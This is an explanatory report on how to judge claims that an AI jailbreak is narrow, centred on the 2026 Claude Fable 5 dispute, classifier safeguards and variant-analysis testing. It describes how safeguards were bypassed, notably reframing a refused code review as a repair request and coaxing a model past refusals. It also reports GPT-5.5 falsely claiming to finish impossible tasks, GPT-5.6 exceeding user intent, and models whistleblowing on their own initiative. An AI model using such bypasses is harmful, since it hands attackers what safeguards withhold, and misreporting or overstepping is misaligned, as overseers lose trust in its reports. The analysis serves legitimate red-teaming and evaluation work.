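# Checking developers' claims that a discovered model vulnerability is narrow

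## What does it mean to call a model vulnerability narrow?

A vulnerability in an AI model is a way of getting the model to do something its developer tried to prevent, such as writing attack software or giving instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks are common, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Customers and governments therefore want to know how far a new vulnerability extends, and developers often answer that it is narrow. But "narrow" has at least five meanings, and a developer can be right about one of them and wrong about the rest.

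### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers first train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Training leaves gaps, so they add safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its July 2026 models, describes two steps. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model determines what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The two larger models in the family also have classifiers that monitor internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, and pause the answer partway while a second check runs.

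Slower controls back these up. OpenAI reviews and can ban accounts that trigger its alarms, and it limits its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology help to users it has vetted. Anthropic lists much the same layers for Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 model: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Classifiers miss some of the material they are meant to catch. On a deliberately hard set of test conversations, OpenAI's system flagged 94.8% of the biology material it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cyber material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one remedy, a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through.

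Because the layers are separate, a person can get past one and still be stopped by the next. In OpenAI's tests of the earlier GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model itself to fail on biology requests, but the classifier behind it identified the serious cases. A bad answer from the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the product customers use. Sometimes the answer comes from a different model. Kovacs reported in the trade outlet SecurityWeek that Anthropic found some outputs one researcher had presented as Fable 5's were not from that model.

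Many kinds of people look for jailbreaks. Developers employ red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and hire outside firms to do the same. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments, and Anthropic has given government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. Bounty programmes pay outsiders, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July. Hobbyists post their finds on social media. Terrorists apparently look for jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

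### Five ways to be narrow

Someone might call a jailbreak narrow for any of several reasons. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to list the security holes in a piece of software. It might work for that request and few others, or it might depend on exact wording, so that the model refuses again if a sentence is changed. It might work on one model, version or product and fail elsewhere. It might be short-lived, because the developer can block it within days. Or it might work everywhere and for years but matter little, because free tools find the same holes. In that last case, the jailbreak lacks what specialists call uplift, which is the help a jailbroken model gives an attacker beyond tools already available.

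A vulnerability can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran 1,500 jailbreaks against leading models in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts those that worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas. Of 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random, 63 met that threshold on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None did on Fable 5 or on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. These jailbreaks therefore worked on a broad range of requests but a narrow range of systems, and most were also confined to one subject area. The team did not check whether the answers were accurate or gave any uplift, so the consequences of these jailbreaks are unknown.

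OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that was broad but short-lived. It barely reduced the model's skill: with blocking switched off, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. That last result covers only this attack, and UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing and expects more red teaming to find similar ones.

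The number of requests a jailbreak works on can overstate or understate the harm it could do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies (2025) gave the example of a model that took them about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A ten-minute technique that works on dozens of kinds of harmful request but fails on biology would count as broad, yet it wouldn't help a bioterrorist. Conversely, a jailbreak that yields a single answer can be serious if that answer reveals an unknown vulnerability in software that millions of machines run.

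The consequence of a jailbreak also depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same output today would give them nothing because every scanner already detects the flaw.

### When is a jailbreak universal?

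The usual opposite of narrow is universal, and people set the bar for it in different places. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three classes. A minor jailbreak usually reaches only into the safety margin, so what comes out is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them. No number marks where "specific" ends and "wide" begins, and the scheme mixes two of the five senses: consequence separates minor from narrow harmful, while the count of behaviours separates narrow harmful from universal. A technique that unblocked a hundred kinds of routine defensive work would be minor however broad it was. (Anthropic's later proposal for scoring severity rates breadth and uplift separately.)

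Other definitions count the requests on which a jailbreak succeeds. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. Writing for a general audience, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, describe the standard more loosely as consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries.

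OpenAI has used at least two standards of its own. When outside red teams tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden output on "multiple examples" before running longer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* was much stricter, requiring one prompt to get answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

Suppose a tester now brings in one technique that works on 60 of FAR.AI's 72 cyber requests and on nothing in biology.

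| Whose bar | What one technique must do | Is this one universal? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours | Arguable |
| UK AISI's GPT-5.5 result, as OpenAI reported it | Succeed on every malicious cyber query supplied | No, it misses 12 |
| Timm and colleagues | Succeed on at least 75% of one domain | Yes, at 83% |
| OpenAI's first filter for GPT-5.6 | Succeed on multiple examples | Yes |
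| OpenAI's biology bounty | Answer all five biology questions with one prompt | No, and four out of five would fail too |

In the second row, "every query" describes what the testers achieved, but they might well have used the same label if the jailbreak had worked on only 95% of queries. Davies instead defines the term by whether the jailbreak lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Under that definition, the 12 failures matter only if one of them is a step the attacker needs.

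Whether a vulnerability seems narrow can depend on whether we count the questions the model answers or the processes it completes. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, UK AISI had a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours, and extended it to multi-step tool use after about two days, but did not get the model to complete a long attack. This is a fairly broad failure if we count questions answered, but not yet a failure if we count completed attacks.

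Who picks the queries matters as much as the threshold. Almost any jailbreak would look universal on a list of near-duplicates, but hardly any would qualify if the list included a few unusual queries. OpenAI supplied the queries for testing its own model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI built its own list and spread half of each domain's requests evenly over six subfields.

These definitions all apply to a single technique, but an attacker can use several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts. Either way, the winner gets all ten answers. A developer can truthfully report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak even when an attacker can get every answer by using several narrow ones.

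### A claim that can turn out false

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding behind the order as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company gave grounds for calling it narrow in two of the five senses. It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read one codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It gave no grounds concerning other wordings, other versions or how long the weakness would last, which is unsurprising in a reply written the same day.

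A claim of narrowness that outsiders can check specifies the technique and its variants, the only behaviours they unblock, the model versions, the type of access, and the uplift. For example, a developer might report that the original prompt and thirty rewordings of it get version 3.1, through an ordinary paid account, to list flaws in source code that the user pastes in, but that none produced a working exploit in ten attempts each. The developer might add that two models already on the market find the same flaws when a user simply asks.

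Anyone with an account can test that claim by rerunning the 30 rewordings. If any of them yields an exploit, the claim is false. If a new rewording yields one, the claim is still true as stated, but it covered too little.

The blank for the model needs the policy in force as well as the version number, because developers change what they mean to block. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, that model permits some searching for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked, so an answer that counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5 may be permitted behavior in Fable 5.1. The blank for uplift needs a date and a list of the tools compared, as the Log4Shell example shows.

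Testers' access to a model varies from one test to another. Timm and colleagues sent text through the developers' APIs and gave the models no tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only inside the company's Codex desktop app. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts live, which no real attacker can do. A result obtained with one kind of access is only some evidence about the others.

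### Four hundred cells

Suppose a tester can try ten harmful tasks with ten wordings of a jailbreak on four models. That makes 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 combinations, each of which can succeed or fail. A researcher reports that wording 1 gets model A to do task 1. That result covers only one combination, so a developer who calls the flaw narrow is making a prediction about the other 399.

Suppose the developer then checks conscientiously, changing one thing at a time.

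| Test | New cells | Total filled |
|---|---|---|
| The original report | 1 | 1 |
| Same wording and model, the other nine tasks | 9 | 10 |
| Same task and model, the other nine wordings | 9 | 19 |
| Same task and wording, the other three models | 3 | 22 |
| Never tried | | 378 empty |

Each of the 378 empty cells differs from the report in at least two respects. Wording 7 might fail on task 1 but work on task 4, and you couldn't tell from the 22 filled cells. An attacker who adapts is likely to end up using a combination from the empty cells.

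The real grid is far larger. Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 67 components, which they say allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Each cell also holds a rate, since a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. The grid doesn't cover two of the five senses of "narrow". To check those, someone has to fill the cells again after every fix and compare every success with other tools. Nobody can test all of this, but engineers don't need to if they can explain why the jailbreak works and use that explanation to predict which cells should fail. Without such an explanation, a vulnerability may look narrow only because people have tested too few cells.

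The same question comes up when nobody has attacked the model. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4. The model showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action. The fault is narrow when measured by number of tasks, but it may be specific to that task or extend to impossible tasks in general, and only testing the model on more of them would show which. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. It added that "absolute rates remain low", but even a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would occur about a hundred times in ten million.

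## What was tested, and by whom, in the dispute over Claude Fable 5?

The US government issued its order against Fable 5 three days after the model's release, and the dispute over whether the jailbreak that prompted the order was narrow lasted until the end of June 2026. Researchers at Amazon tested the model, the National Security Agency reportedly checked their result, Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, and outside experts gave opinions on a paper that the public apparently still hasn't seen. Nearly all of them published conclusions, but only Anthropic, whose product was off the market, published much detail.

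### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released two products that day on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notifies the user. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

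Under this arrangement, what users gain from a jailbreak depends on how far it reaches. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, reports a colleague's warning that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give every user the full abilities of Mythos 5. A jailbreak that got only a little way past the classifiers might give them nothing that Opus 4.8 wouldn't.

Reports differ on who did the testing before launch. Anthropic said in its launch statement, as ITPro quoted it, that an external bug bounty had involved more than 1,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak, and that outside red teams had not found one either. Uren attributes the 1,000 hours to UK AISI, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributes them to internal and external red teams together. The launch statement is the better authority.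 The difference matters a little, because testing by bounty hunters is not the same evidence as testing by government specialists.

Anthropic later gave a larger total, "thousands of hours", which covered work by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff. The US government's involvement is hard to reconcile with TechSpot's report that Fable 5 launched without any briefing for the government. A source close to the company gave the opposite account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

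Anthropic claimed only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. UK AISI had already got past the model's safeguards for individual cybersecurity questions.

### Pliny's screenshots

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to write prompts, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published an alleged copy of the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that set its tone and refusal rules.

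Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak, and part of the disagreement is about what the word means. The company uses it only for techniques that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. But safety training is also a safeguard, and if the screenshots are genuine, Pliny got past it. It is still unsettled whether the model produced anything harmful.

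The public evidence on that point is Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's reading of them. Anthropic attributed some of the outputs to a different model and said the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The screenshots show that the method worked at least once on the requests pictured, but they don't include a success rate or a list of failures.

Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past its safeguards. This is limited evidence, because a log review finds only the misuse that the reviewers' tools can detect, and a technique that evades the classifiers may evade those tools as well.

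### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was stress-testing Fable 5 in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way to get information that could help in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told him about the jailbreak the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

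It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, notes that one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. It isn't clear whether they had tested Fable 5 themselves or were passing on what they had heard about Amazon's result. If each of the six companies had found a separate jailbreak, that would have been strong evidence against a claim of narrowness, but repeated reports of the same finding would add nothing. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak.

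There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given a 90-minute deadline but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

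The letter came about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, which left little time for testing. In its reply that evening, Anthropic did not claim to have tried the technique on other tasks. According to TechSpot, the shutdown also locked out UK AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time. UK AISI is one of the few outside bodies equipped to measure how far the jailbreak went.

### What the government said the flaw was

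In calls with officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the flaw was narrow and not a full jailbreak of the safeguards. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He found it hard to see how anyone could call "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" not serious, as quoted by TechSpot.

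If that description is right, the jailbreak was broad by any standard, because Mythos can find unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks. But press accounts of the post mention no task, output or success rate that would support the description.

Some coverage likewise described the technique as giving access to the underlying Mythos model. Every answer that Fable 5 gives without handing the request to Opus 4.8 does literally come from that model, but that doesn't mean the user can get everything Mythos 5 would provide.

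Someone familiar with the government's thinking made a more modest complaint, telling Axios that Anthropic should have fixed the flaw or paused access "rather than dismissing as isolated". The objection is fair, because one report can't show that a failure is isolated and Anthropic had published no search for related failures.

The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, may have run its own test. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to audit Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded the safeguards could be stripped away. It is unclear whether the NSA repeated the experiment or only read the report, and whether "stripped away" refers to one kind of request or to all of them. The NSA appears to have published nothing on the subject.

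TechSpot, citing The Economist, reports that Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No agency has confirmed this. If true, it helps to explain why officials were alarmed about the underlying model's ability, but it doesn't show how much of that ability Amazon's technique released. Four days after the order, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that officials hadn't released much about what Amazon had found.

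### What Amazon's researchers did

The best public description of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic showed her the unpublished paper and asked what she thought. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic isn't paying her.

By her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source software with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

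Using both kinds of code was sensible. A model may have read about a catalogued flaw during training and could identify it from memory, but it has to find a newly planted flaw by examining the code. Still, neither kind of test shows whether Fable 5 would find a serious unknown flaw in real software when a user asks for a repair, which is the ability that had worried people about Mythos.

Moussouris and the administration described the output very differently, partly because a test for a patch can also help an attacker. To check a patch, a programmer typically runs an input that triggers the flaw in the old code and confirms that it no longer does so in the new code. An attacker can use the same input to confirm that unpatched copies are vulnerable. Moussouris herself said, in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the scripts could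 be turned into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. People familiar with Amazon's worries, quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, said the company was mainly worried about proofs of concept. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points to a risk even without the scripts, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws.

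Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed any safeguard, because defenders need to make exactly these requests. The point about defenders' needs is persuasive, but the claim that no safeguard was bypassed is less so. Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws, then found some when the request was reworded. Anthropic later described the finding as "a method of bypassing Fable 5’s safeguards".

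Her review doesn't say how many programs the researchers tried, how often the repair request worked, or what Mythos and Opus produced, so readers can't judge the method's scope from it. The last omission is frustrating because the researchers seem to have set up the right comparison. Opus's results would show what a user could get from a weaker model already on sale, and Mythos's would show roughly what the underlying model can do with fewer safeguards. The technique gave no uplift on this code if Fable 5's repairs covered only the flaws that Opus found, but it gave some if they came closer to Mythos's results.

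Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, but Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said he had reviewed the research too. TechSpot reports that he saw "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction. Both publicly opposed the export controls, and Anthropic had chosen one of them as a reviewer.

### The open letter

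Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The signatories acknowledged that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they are not uniquely good at it. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi can review code in much the same way.

The signatories knew from their own work what other models can do, and the view of a large group of practitioners is decent evidence on that subject. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues across the industry hadn't yet read the paper, so the signatories were in a poor position to judge what else the technique might unblock. They also mentioned that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day. That shows the classifiers blocked many harmless requests, but they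 could still have missed harmful ones.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, made the same case about uplift in more detail. An attacker who receives a repaired program still has to work out which weakness the model found and then build the exploit. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 give the same help to anyone who asks, so the attacker has gained nothing. The argument works if those models would also find the flaw. If the flaw were subtler, the repair itself would be valuable because it would show the attacker where to look.

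### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

On 12 June, the day of the order, Anthropic described Amazon's result as a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It also reported its own tests of whether weaker models could find the flaws and write such code.

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Models that matched it, according to Anthropic |
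|---|---|
| Identified a number of vulnerabilities | "Many" weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them | All the models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The claim about finding the flaws is the weaker of the two. It covers "many" models, not all, and Anthropic named only three. It is unclear whether Haiku 4.5, for instance, could find the flaws itself or only write the exploit once somebody had shown it where to look, which is usually much easier. Anthropic didn't report the prompts, the number of attempts or what hints, if any, the models received.

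Even so, this is good evidence about how much extra help Fable 5 gave in finding the flaws in Amazon's report. Anyone looking for those flaws could have used Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a US export order doesn't prevent that.

The result is much poorer evidence about other tasks, because a test that every model passes is too easy to reveal differences between them. If a mathematician and eight schoolchildren all get full marks on a page of long division, you learn that long division doesn't require a mathematician, but you can't conclude that the mathematician can do nothing more.

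A harder test would use, say, twenty flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic would give the code to Fable 5 as it stood in June and ask only for repairs. If Fable 5 repaired one or two, the technique would indeed reach little beyond routine work. If it repaired eighteen, the public could get much of what the classifiers were meant to withhold by making an innocent-looking request. The second result is a real possibility because Fable 5 answers repair requests with the same model that powers Mythos 5.

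Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That would be true if the company had run the harder test and Fable 5 had failed it, or if Amazon's examples were all easy and nobody had tried harder ones, and Anthropic has not said which happened.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend after the order. Talks at the Commerce Department began on 15 June, with CAISI researchers present, eWeek reports. A day later they had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of American organisations that it deemed trustworthy, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government was relying on who the users were rather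 than on what the classifiers could stop. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's main result, that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

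The figure applies to "the specific technique" that Amazon reported, and Anthropic didn't say how many prompts it tried or how much they varied. Even if only 1% of attempts get through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker might lose the account well before the hundredth try, so the number of attempts Anthropic allows matters as much as the block rate.

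Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. This at least partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

Outsiders can easily measure how often classifiers block harmless requests. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5, and the model's original classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The same kind of test on ordinary debugging requests, with and without the new classifier, would show how much the fix hindered programmers.

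The fix also seems to have achieved little if Anthropic was right that the technique gave no uplift. Fable 5 hands a blocked request to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. A user who submits Amazon's code may therefore still get the flaws found. If the same is true of all code, the new classifier barely inconveniences attackers. It can hinder them more than that only if Fable 5 was finding flaws in some code that Opus 4.8 misses, which would mean the technique gave some uplift.

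Anthropic also reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI knows this kind of system well. It and UK AISI had earlier found a range of vulnerabilities in several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had given them to test. CAISI's praise for the old safeguards is striking because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order.

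But CAISI appears to have published no statement of its own on Fable 5, and Anthropic gave no details of CAISI's methods or results. The praise also doesn't settle the argument about scope, because safeguards can resist nearly every attack and still have one weakness that lets an attacker do a great deal.

### What is still missing

Set against the five senses of "narrow", the published tests are most informative about consequences and leave large gaps elsewhere.

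| Sense of "narrow" | Closest public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Works on few requests | Fable 5 repaired known and planted flaws | Results for other kinds of cyber task framed as repairs |
| Depends on exact wording | Fable 5 refused a review and accepted a repair | Success rates for many rewordings, with and without the new classifier |
| Works on few systems | Other models found the same flaws without a jailbreak | Little to settle, since a model that answers the plain request needs no jailbreak |
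| Short-lived | A new classifier 18 days after the order | Repeated outside tests of that classifier |
| Matters little | Weaker models matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples | The same comparison on flaws that weaker models miss |

The most serious gap is in the row on requests. Many legitimate jobs require a model to understand how an attack works, including repairing code, writing tests and explaining why a patch matters. Fable 5 might have treated requests for the other jobs as it treated the repair request, or its classifiers might have caught them all. We can't learn which by reproducing Fable 5's answers on GPT-5.5, however many models Anthropic adds to the list.

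It is also unknown whether anyone used the technique before Anthropic blocked it. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for earlier uses of the repair request, but an attacker's request to fix some code would look much like any programmer's.

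Amazon's paper would fill some of these gaps, including the missing results for Mythos and Opus. Amazon has said it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments about security risks, and neither it nor Anthropic appears to have released the paper.

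## How do testers search for variants of a reported failure?

Neither Anthropic nor the US government appears to have published a search for other requests that Fable 5 would have answered the same way as the repair request. Software engineers routinely do this kind of search, which they call variant analysis. A variant is a changed form of a reported failure that works through the same weakness. Engineers find variants by first identifying the weakness, which is much harder in a model than in ordinary code.

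### Variant analysis in software

An engineer who receives a bug report looks for the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the attack possible, and then looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Stone (2022), who tracked exploited flaws for Google's Project Zero, gives an iPhone bug as an example of what happens when engineers don't do this. Data could overflow the memory reserved for it, and the fix checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. Attackers later exploited the missing check. An engineer who had described the root cause as "the code uses a size without checking it" would probably have tested both ends of the range, and then every other place where the code uses a size.

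Stone also counted how often attackers come back like this. By 15 June 2022, researchers had caught attackers using 18 zero-days that year, meaning flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. The share for the whole year was a little lower. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) lists 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%, up from 25% in 2020. (Google also wrote that more than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days from the previous two years, but its own count is eight, which is 19.5%.)

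These percentages don't measure how likely a newly reported flaw is to have a variant. Google started from flaws attackers had used and looked for earlier related flaws, so its figures leave out patched flaws that no attacker returned to. The rise since 2020 is also hard to interpret, because vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly or defenders may have become better at recognising variants. Google thinks several such causes probably contributed.

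Some variants don't exist yet when the original report comes in, so even a perfect search at that time would miss them. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traces a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that engineers fixed completely in 2013. A large rewrite of the code brought the flaw back in 2016, and it stayed there until January 2022, when engineers fixed it again because attackers were using it. Developers change their models and classifiers every few months, so the results of a variant search on a model go out of date much sooner.

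### The search on a model, step by step

For example, to find out how far the failure with Amazon's repair request went, a tester would first reproduce it by running the reported prompt in fresh conversations on the same model version and recording how often it worked. One run isn't enough because results can vary. In *Bloom*, which presents a tool for measuring how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour, but varied a lot from run to run for those in between. The tester would also need to confirm which model answered, since Fable 5 hands some requests to Opus 4.8.

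The tester then removes one part of the prompt at a time and reruns it to see which parts matter. Anthropic did this with its auditing tool Petri to study whistleblowing, in which a model working inside a fictional company discloses apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. The researchers removed four ingredients of the scenario in turn and tested seven models. Taking away the model's freedom to act independently usually lowered the whistleblowing score most. GPT-5's score, for instance, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models also tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean, so they may have been reacting to how the story was set up more than to any harm.

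Removing parts of a prompt one at a time can mislead testers. If either of two phrases is enough to get past the safeguards, the prompt still works when only one is removed, so both look unnecessary. Testers can catch this by also starting from the plain request and adding one part at a time.

Once the tester knows which part of the technique matters, they hold it fixed and vary the request. For Amazon's technique, that part is presumably the framing as a repair. The new requests would cover other kinds of flaw, other programming languages, other cyber tasks and a few restricted subjects outside computing. The tester also needs to try each request without the technique, because if the model answers the plain version, there was no safeguard to get past.

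After that, the tester keeps the request the same but varies its wording, human language and length, and whether the model has tools such as the ability to run code. Differences in length at first misled Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on bad financial advice until it misbehaved, then on good advice. It recovered within 40 examples and stayed well behaved when they tried to corrupt it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched the lengths, they could corrupt the recovered model. They were varying training data, but a tester who compares a long jailbreak with short rewordings could also mistake an effect of length for an effect of wording.

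Changing one thing at a time still leaves most of the 400 combinations of request, wording and tools untested, so the tester should also try some chosen at random.

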